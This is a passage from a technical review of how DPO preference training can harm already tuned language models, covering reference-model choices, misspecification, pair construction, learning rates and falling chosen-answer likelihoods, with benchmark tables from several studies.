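The constrained loss beat DPO by about one point on two of the tests and by 3.7 on Arena-Hard, where the 90% confidence intervals are close but don't overlap. The starting AlpacaEval score is about half the 26.0 that Meng and colleagues reported for this model, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. None of these tests covers mathematics or refusals.

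In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference worse by fine-tuning the Instruct model on the rejected answers from part of the dataset. They then ran preference training on the remaining pairs with correct labels. The last two columns show AlpacaEval 2 scores, this time with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Share of data used to spoil the model | Pairs where the reference favours the rejected answer | DPO | Constrained loss |
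|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

The constrained loss recovered far more quality than DPO from the same starting point, so pushing harder on the preference pairs helped. But the spoiled model was both the starting model and the reference, so DPO may have done badly because it started from a worse model rather than because it had a poor reference. A run that started from the spoiled model but used the original as its reference would separate the two causes.

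An earlier theoretical paper has a similar problem. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO depends on the quality of the SFT model because the size and direction of the gradient vary with the two answers' starting probabilities. However, their plot sets both reference probabilities to 1, which in effect removes the reference. In standard DPO, each answer's ratio to the reference starts at 1, whatever the model's quality.

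### Ignoring the reference when it is wrong

Yuan and colleagues propose a smaller change, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), which replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the loss with $\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the reference gives the rejected answer a higher probability, HyPO treats the two answers as equally likely under the reference. In the example with a reference gap of −10, the weight then starts at 0.73 and is still 0.50 when the model being trained gives both answers equal probability. Pairs that the reference ranks correctly have the same weight as in DPO, so the change doesn't stop training from pushing the two answers further apart.

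In a controlled comparison, the team trained the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B with HyPO and with DPO, both at β = 0.01. The HyPO model assigned a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one in 60.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model. The HyPO model's answers also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model's.

The full version of HyPO also uses a stronger reference, already trained with SimPO, and subtracts a further 10 from every gap. On AlpacaEval 2, the SFT model scored 24.3 after DPO, 28.8 with the change to the reference gap alone and 34.7 with the full method, so more than half the improvement came from the two additions. When Yang and colleagues tried clipping the reference gap at zero on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model scored only 23.9, compared with 34.0 for their own loss.

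The GSM8K results are less favourable to HyPO:

| | Before | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fresh SFT | 34.6 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, fresh SFT | 50.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.8 | 73.5 | 70.3 |

Yuan and colleagues write that HyPO maintains or improves performance on every task they tested, but it lowered GSM8K scores in all four models and did worse than DPO in three. The Llama Instruct model lost 4.5 points with HyPO and 1.3 with DPO. If wrongly ranked pairs were the main cause of the damage, correcting them should have reduced the loss. SimPO, which has no reference model, also lowered the score more than DPO did, to 71.3.

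DPO's loss of 1.3 points is surprisingly small, given that DPO lowered the same Instruct model's score by 14 to 19 points in Meng and colleagues' tests. The chat scores after DPO were similar, at 40.9 here and 40.3 in Meng's first run, and both teams put five worked examples in the GSM8K prompt. Some of Yuan and colleagues' checkpoints came from Meng's release, so the difference may come from the testing as well as the training. The choice of reference can't explain it, because both teams' DPO runs used the same tuned model as the reference.

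### Rewards that the model cannot represent

When a network can't represent the true reward, DPO has to settle for an approximation, and statisticians call the model "misspecified". *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that this approximation is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)\big).$$

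Here $P^*$ is the true chance that one answer beats another, $P_\theta$ is the chance predicted by the model's implicit rewards, and $n$ is the number of times the comparison appears in the data. Common comparisons therefore influence the result more than rare ones.

The paper's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single weight $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities in the ratio $e^{\theta}:e^{-\theta}:1$. $\theta$ starts at 0, so all three are equally likely at first. Raising $\theta$ is the only way to make A more likely relative to C, but it also makes B, the best answer, less likely.

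Suppose the dataset consists almost entirely of comparisons between A and C. A really is better, so DPO raises $\theta$. The proof covers large values of β, but the example is easy to solve at β = 1:

| Training | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO, only A against C | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 1.17 |
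| DPO, only A against B | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 1.42 |

With the wrong mix of pairs, DPO makes the model worse than it was at the start, even with unlimited data and labels that follow the true rewards. More training on the same mix would not help. RLHF with accurate rewards avoids this because it optimises the model's average reward over all its answers, while DPO only fits the comparisons in its data.

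If the same thing happens in large models, training on a dataset with many chat pairs and few mathematics pairs could make a model better at chat but worse at mathematics. The example doesn't show how likely this is. Its model has one weight, whereas a language model has billions and may fit the pairs in a typical dataset without much conflict.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate adjustable number to each stored answer's implicit reward during training. These numbers account for the preferences that the model can't represent. A penalty limits how much they also account for the part of the reward that should change the model.

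The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. In a second set of runs, each training pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer to an MMLU-Pro question.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 48.3 |
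| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

Training with DPO on UltraFeedback lowered scores in several subjects, which can't be seen from the average. History fell from 38.1 to 32.6 and law from 27.3 to 23.6, while mathematics rose from 11.8 to 16.5. AuxDPO raised all ten published subject scores. Its biology score rose from 55.9 to 75.1, a surprisingly large gain from general preference data, though part of it may reflect better-formatted answers rather than more knowledge. The results show that AuxDPO can work better than DPO, but they don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's losses.

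### How closely to hold the reference

If the reference is a poor guide, a lower β should help by letting the model move away from it. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on two 7B models that had only been through SFT, one built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained for up to three passes on UltraFeedback and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. "Ranking" in the table is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer was more likely than the rejected one.

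| β | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, ranking | Tulu 2, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% | 10.0 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Chat quality peaked at a β of 0.01 or 0.02, well below the common setting of 0.1, and fell quickly when β was lowered further, even though the rankings kept improving. In both models, the run that ranked the most pairs correctly produced the worst answers of any DPO run, and Tulu 2 broke down altogether. This is a serious problem for the idea that DPO should make every chosen answer more likely than its rejected partner, which is the goal of both HyPO and the constrained loss.

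Liu and colleagues also measured how the probability of each token in the vocabulary changed in the Mistral model. A few tokens changed far more than the rest, and a smaller β increased the share of tokens with large changes. They suggest that these extreme changes make the model unstable. They then tested two alternatives to the reference term, including one with no reference, and neither beat DPO with a well-chosen β.

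### Updating the reference during training

In Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, the reference moves along with the model. A "hard" update copies the current model into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A "soft" update blends the weights of the two models after each step:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

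The team calls the resulting method trust-region DPO (TR-DPO).

A run with hard updates is in effect a series of short DPO runs. At each update, every pair gets its full starting weight back, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly. Nothing ties the final model to the original one. Gorbatovski and colleagues found less over-optimisation with hard updates, although both features would be expected to increase it.

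The proposed reason is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. The curvature with respect to the margin $u$ is $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, which falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at 5. The hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that once the chosen answers start to lose probability, a flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse, and that resetting the margin restores the curvature.

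In 100 runs on the small tree from Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO moved probability onto unseen sequences, whereas TR-DPO moved it away from them. With Pythia models, TR-DPO produced better answers at the same KL divergence from the original model. On an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, TR-DPO raised the Arena-Hard score by up to 9.5 points more than DPO did.

Yuan and colleagues also tried TR-DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With TR-DPO, the model scored 46.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 32.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9 and 31.5 with DPO. Moving the reference can therefore improve a tuned model's chat quality. It is less clear whether doing so is safe for other skills, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely followed the distance from the starting model, and TR-DPO removes the restraint on that distance.

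### Using a stronger reference

The reference doesn't have to be a copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried two more capable models as references and found that they improved DPO only when compatible with the model being trained. Compatibility seemed to depend on similar architectures or pre-training data, though the two models didn't need the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). HyPO also benefited from a stronger reference, without which its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 34.7 to 29.3 on the SFT version of Llama 3 and from 49.5 to 45.3 on the Instruct version.

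This evidence supports the view that a poor reference limits DPO, but counts against the broader claim that measuring from a reference is a mistake. The number of wrongly ranked pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the SimPO-trained reference still favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs.

A stronger reference may help because the margins no longer all start at zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers is 30 under the reference and 10 under the model in training. The pair starts with a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88. If the gaps are swapped, the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the model's gap is smaller than the reference's.

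That should help a tuned model, which has much to preserve, but the GSM8K scores don't show a benefit. Llama 3 Instruct lost 4.5 points in the HyPO run, which used the stronger reference. That run also changed the loss in two other ways, so a fairer test would run vanilla DPO on the Instruct model twice, changing only the reference, and measure mathematics and refusals as well as chat.

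## Fifth explanation: the pairs and the settings do the damage

DPO trains a model to favour whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. According to the fifth explanation, this damages a tuned model only when the two answers differ too little, when the chosen answers aren't better in the ways that matter, or when training is too aggressive or runs too long. The strongest support comes from the December 2025 Olmo 3 report, which compares DPO with SFT on the same answers.

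### The same answers with and without a contrast

Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered their 7B checkpoint's average score, while DPO, which paired the same answers with Qwen3 0.6B's, raised it. The individual scores show where the gains and losses were:

| Benchmark | Before | More SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
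| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGIEval (school and entrance exams) | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BBH | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

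DPO improved seven of the ten scores, including all four in mathematics and programming, but it lowered the IFEval score by 4.5 points, slightly more than SFT did.

The SFT result is surprising because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these tests, far above the checkpoint's 70.3. The team conjectures that the checkpoint had nothing to gain by imitating Qwen3 32B's answers because they were still weaker than the examples it had already learned from.

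The DPO model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 74.1 with DPO beforehand and 71.9 without it, though these averages come from single runs, so the exact difference is uncertain. Reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score from 75.9 to 82.3, which more than made up for the earlier loss. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model even when each had up to 32 attempts per problem. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

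However, Ettinger and colleagues modified the DPO loss by dividing each log-ratio by the length of the answer in tokens, as in Yuan's study but without the SFT term. They set β to 5. For two answers of 50 tokens each, this makes the loss identical to vanilla DPO at the usual β of 0.1, and for two answers of 5,000 tokens each, it matches vanilla DPO at β = 0.001. The low learning rate did more than β to keep the model close to its starting point. For the released 7B reasoning model, the rate was 8 × 10⁻⁸, less than a tenth of that in the original DPO experiments.

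Olmo 3 therefore shows that a close variant of vanilla DPO can improve a heavily fine-tuned model using answers that would harm it under SFT. The checkpoint had not yet been through preference training, though, so it was less thoroughly tuned than a typical released Instruct model.

### Learning from the difference

The idea behind these pairs comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even if it could already write an answer as good as the better one.

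They first tested this on released Llama Instruct models. They took UltraFeedback and removed every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, coding and instruction following.

| | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
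| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

A second test used the 8B model's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen answers and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3 and GSM8K from 83.7 to 84.2, but lowered BBH from 72.7 to 71.4. Swapping the labels lowered the average to 63.2. These changes are small, but they are evidence that DPO does not have to damage a tuned model, even when the chosen answers are its own.

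A third experiment used a difference that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings per answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9, and the team trained it on answers with fewer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

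The model learned the direction of the preference, as Geng and colleagues predicted, but it turned nearly every word into a heading, even though no answer in the data had more than three headings. The labels were consistent and the contrast was clear, yet the output would be useless to a reader. This result supports delta learning, but it is also a case of over-optimisation.

The team also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A student model learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on its cosine similarity α to the true vector. Training can improve the student if

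$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_\Delta\rangle>0.$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ belong to the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The student's error, $e_0$, is the part of its direction at right angles to the truth, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. The first term is the useful signal, and the second is harmful when the teachers' difference reinforces the student's existing errors. In many dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the second term is usually close to zero.

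The condition is harder to meet when the student is already accurate. If accuracy rises from 67% to 90%, the factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ drops from 0.75 to about 0.10, while the harmful term shrinks by only about a third for the same angle between the errors. If large language models behave similarly, a well-tuned model gains less from a given contrast and is more easily harmed by its flaws.

### When contrast is not enough

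At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B to prefer answers from Qwen2.5 3B over those from Qwen2.5 1.5B. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, and GSM8K rose from 76.0 to 83.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, which used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave an average of 63.0.

They then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models, always using the larger model's answers as the preferred ones. GPT-4o rated the answers on a five-point scale. Benchmark scores rose as the average difference in rating between the paired answers increased to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

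Training on two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that all these answers were much better than the trained model's own, so lowering the probability of the rejected ones taught it to avoid good behaviour. They leave open what, besides size, makes a difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers useful.

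Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem with Olmo 3's Instruct model. They updated an older data pipeline with better models and a better judge, but the new data gave an average benchmark score of 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data. They suspected that the new answers were too uniformly good to provide a contrast. Adding answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B gave 60.4.

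### The quality of the chosen answer

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes instead that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Its experiments also used the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. A reward model scored several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, so the team could vary the quality of the chosen answer separately from the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

| Change to the pairs | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
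|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, similar gap | 7.1 to 8.7 |
| Wider gap, chosen answers of roughly similar quality | 3.0 to 4.6 |
| Wider gap, same chosen quality | 0.8 to 1.4 |

The middle row overstates the effect of the gap, because the chosen answers were also better in the datasets with wider gaps. The last row is the fairer test, and the gap made little difference there.

The two studies conflict less than their headline claims suggest. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers matters until it reaches the level of the model in training, after which improvements add little. Many of UltraFeedback's answers come from older models and may fall below that level. The studies also emphasise different measures. The table above shows judged chat quality, while Geng and colleagues averaged scores mostly from tests with right answers. Widening the gap between chosen and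 rejected answers can also stop helping once the gap is large enough, as the plateau in Geng and colleagues' results shows.

Whether DPO improved or damaged the model's ability to follow precise instructions depended on the dataset. The SFT model scored 74.3 on IFEval, which measures this ability, before DPO. After training on pairs from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, it scored between 66.5 and 72.7, with the lowest score coming from the poorest chosen answers. When the team repeated the comparison with UltraFeedback pairs, using the same starting model and method, IFEval scores rose to between 75.8 and 77.4. GSM8K scores rose in every run, even with the poorest pairs.

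Released Instruct models can also keep their mathematical ability after DPO on a narrow dataset. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two Qwen2.5 Instruct models on safety preferences. Averaged over the three models, the GSM8K score went from 78.8% to 79.0% and the MMLU score from 65.9% to 65.3%. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell further, from 74.7% to 71.3%.

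### How a small bias becomes a rule

A formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to explain why careless pairs can do so much harm. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two answers in each pair are independent given the prompt, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

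Suppose a prompt has one long answer and one short one, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The long answer makes up 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones, so its odds among the chosen answers are 2.25 times its odds among the rejected ones. For the model that minimises the DPO loss, the odds of giving the long answer are 2.25 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, that model gives the long answer 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, and it gives the long answer 99.97% of the time.

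A mild tendency in the data therefore becomes an almost fixed rule, whether or not anyone meant to teach it. Real training runs stop well before this optimum, but they move towards it. The exponent also explains how a model can show a tendency more strongly than its chosen answers do, as in the experiment with headings.

Chosen and rejected answers often differ in length unintentionally. In the unfiltered Olmo 3 pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of cases. For the Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the model did better after reinforcement learning.

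### Two cases where the pairs taught the fault

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese. SFT had damaged the models' reasoning, and the 8B model skipped reasoning in 64.5% of its answers, so the team used DPO to restore it. Each model wrote four answers per prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated them. The team ranked the answers by a combination of rating, reasoning language and length. It also required the chosen answer's final text to be longer than the rejected one's.

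The repair partly worked. The 8B model's benchmark average rose from 49.0 to 59.2, regaining about half the points it had lost through SFT, and the 30B model's rose from 61.9 to 64.2.

The benchmark's instructions were to reply with only the letter of the correct option. Before SFT, 99% of answers complied. SFT reduced this to 70%, and DPO to 10%. On questions about Hong Kong law, the 30B model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 because 29 of its 84 answers didn't start with a letter. The model may have known many of the answers that the scoring program failed to read.

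Cheng and colleagues blame their selection rule, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following the format. The judge's preferences are a less likely cause. Half of the candidate answers came from a prompt that asked for extreme detail, and the judge rated these lower on average than the answers to the plain prompt.

The second case went in the opposite direction. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted the 27B model Qwen3.8 to read and write single bytes instead of ordinary tokens. The converted model often repeated itself, so the team sampled its answers and trained it to prefer clean ones to repetitive ones. The loss was length-normalised and included a required margin and an SFT term, so this wasn't standard DPO either.

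The table shows the three rounds of training. The GSM8K figures come from 300 problems, on which the model scored 97.7% beforehand.

| Round | Faulty answers afterwards | GSM8K | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 7.7% | 80.7% | 136 characters |
| SFT on its own clean answers, then DPO | – | 92.7% | 210 characters |
| Further training against repetition | 0.2% | – | 28 characters |

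The last round almost eliminated the faulty answers, which had made up 11.9% of samples at the start, but it did so largely by removing the reasoning. Of 252 answers that should have contained reasoning, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of it. For logic problems, the team had chosen the correct answer with the shortest reasoning, which favoured answers with hardly any.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule. The chosen answer's reasoning now had to be at least a quarter as long as the rejected answer's and in the same language, and the two answers' total lengths had to be as close as possible. They wanted the answers to differ systematically only in the fault that training was meant to remove.

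In both cases the model learned something the pairs rewarded. A different loss might have slowed this, but it would still have favoured longer answers in the first case and shorter reasoning in the second.

### Learning rate and the amount of training

The second part of the explanation is how hard developers run DPO. Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of pairs and made a single pass through them, so more pairs also meant more updates. AlpacaEval 2 and ZebraLogic scores rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell. AIME 2024 scores were still rising when the other two had started to drop. No single stopping point suited every skill, so the team tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate.

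Very small runs can fail too. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 218 pairs for 28 steps, it ranked just 37.5% of pairs correctly and its output became more repetitive.

Studies rarely vary the learning rate alone, but multiplying the rate by the number of updates allows a rough comparison across runs. Many optimisers change each weight by about the learning rate at every step, so this product roughly indicates how far the weights could move.

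| Run | Peak learning rate | Updates | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,170 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | AIME 2024: 69.6 → 74.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Instruct | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,030 | 2 × 10⁻³ | MATH: 65.1 → 79.6 |
| Byte-level 27B, DPO alone | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 140 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | GSM8K: 97.7 → 80.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusal pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Refusals: 74.4 → 33.4 |

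The Olmo runs lowered the learning rate steadily, so their true totals are about half those shown. The Instruct run could still move the model much further than the two harmful runs could, and its mathematics improved a great deal. Its safety score rose slightly, from 89.5 to 89.9, although the 32B version's fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The amount of training can't explain the pattern by itself. The models, losses and pairs all differ, and a few large steps may do more harm than many small ones.

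Training on the same pairs again adds updates but no new information. Win rates can rise for a few passes and then fall sharply, as the evidence on early stopping showed. Ettinger and colleagues made only one pass, so their results don't separate the effect of repetition from that of extra updates.

It is still unclear whether LoRA does less damage than full training. KBTG's financial models improved slightly with LoRA, but Yuan's model lost 30 points on routing with it. Neither study ran full training on the same pairs for comparison.

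### Damage from the model's own, correctly labelled answers

This explanation has the most difficulty with results where the pairs had no obvious fault. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, tuned models wrote their own answers and the labels favoured refusals, yet refusals collapsed. A defender of DPO could attribute this to the high learning rate and to the fact that most pairs contained two refusals. But pairs without a useful contrast are not always harmful. In the headings experiment, training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left the count almost unchanged. The defender still has to explain which low-contrast pairs cause a collapse. Similarity between the answers, the second explanation, is one possible reason.

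The damage from the first round of training on the byte-level model is harder to attribute to poor pairs. The model had written both answers in each pair, and they differed greatly in length: the median chosen answer was 634 bytes and the median rejected one 4,918 bytes. The chosen answer was shorter in 99% of pairs. Yet the model's answers to GSM8K problems tripled in average length, from 1,198 to 3,681 bytes, and accuracy fell by 17 points, so the model was not simply copying the length of the chosen answers. However, the team checked correctness only for logic problems, so other chosen answers could have been fluent but wrong.

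Better labels didn't stop Llama 3 from getting worse at mathematics in Meng and colleagues' tests either, though the same recipe didn't harm Gemma 2's mathematics. Each model wrote its own answers, so the pairs may have differed in some important way, but a defender of DPO would have to identify that difference.

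## Does a falling probability for the chosen answer signal harm?

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answers. Under the second and third explanations, this is a possible sign of damage, since the lost probability may go to worse answers. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that the usual training recipe makes the fall mathematically inevitable, even when DPO works. This argument depends on where the chosen answers came from. Experiments have also found cases where the probability fell without harm, and others where the model was damaged even though the probability did not fall.

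### Why the probability should fall

In the usual recipe, a developer fine-tunes a model on the chosen answers, freezes a copy as the reference and then runs DPO on pairs with the same chosen answers. If the fine-tuning worked perfectly, the chosen answers would look like random samples from the reference model. Their average implicit reward would then be

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big]&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\\
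&=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]\\
&=-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Any change to the model's output probabilities lowers the average log-probability of answers sampled from the reference model, because the average drop equals a KL divergence, which is positive when the distributions differ. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The first answer's log-probability rises by 0.59 and the second's falls by 1.61. The reference model samples each answer half the time, so the average change is −0.51.

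Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the implicit reward of the chosen answers stayed above zero. Cai and colleagues' programming experiment is also consistent with this, because their model had learned from GPT-4o's solutions before DPO used such solutions as the chosen answers.

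An expected fall can still be harmful. Rafailov and colleagues note that the probability moves to answers outside the data, which could cause over-fitting. In their later over-optimisation study, they compared win rates with the implicit reward of held-out chosen answers. As that reward dropped, the win rate first rose and then fell. They conclude that likelihoods must fall for the model to improve. But under this recipe every change, good or bad, lowers the average, so the fall mainly measures how far the model has moved.

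### When the chosen answers come from elsewhere

An already tuned model has often never trained on the chosen answers in the new dataset. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution those answers come from, the same algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]-\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big].$$

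The right-hand side is the reference model's distance from the chosen answers minus the trained model's distance. If the reference model already matches the chosen answers, its distance is zero and their log-probability can only fall. If people or another model wrote the answers, the reference model's distance is large, and the answers' log-probability rises whenever training brings the model closer to them. A fall then means that the model has moved away from the answers it was supposed to prefer, and the argument from the usual recipe doesn't explain why.

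On-policy pairs are an intermediate case. If the reference model wrote both answers and a judge picked the better one, the two together are still random samples, so their implicit rewards average $-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$. For an average margin of $u$ on new pairs, the chosen answers' average implicit reward is therefore

$$\frac{u}{2}-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big].$$

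With β = 0.1 and a margin of 1.5, the chosen answers gain probability only if the divergence is below 7.5, or about 0.026 per token for an answer of 284 tokens. For small updates, the margin grows in proportion to the size of the update and the divergence grows with the square of that size, so the chosen answers should gain probability at first and lose it later. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the chosen answers lost probability only in the on-policy runs, which also gave the best scores.

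### A positive chosen reward as a sign of health

One study of tool-using agents supports the view that a falling probability for the chosen answer is a warning. Jiaqiang Tang, in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on a customer-service benchmark with 375 tasks. In each task, a simulated customer makes a request, and the model must call the right tools in the right order. Tang selected tasks where the model had both succeeded and failed, and found the turn where the two attempts diverged. The action from the successful attempt became the chosen answer, and the action from the failed attempt became the rejected one. After filtering out candidates that conflicted with the benchmark's record of correct actions, Tang had 161 pairs.

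Tang tried 16 combinations of settings with vanilla DPO and LoRA, and published the training statistics for three:

| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Implicit-reward accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Airline, retail and banking improved |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail |

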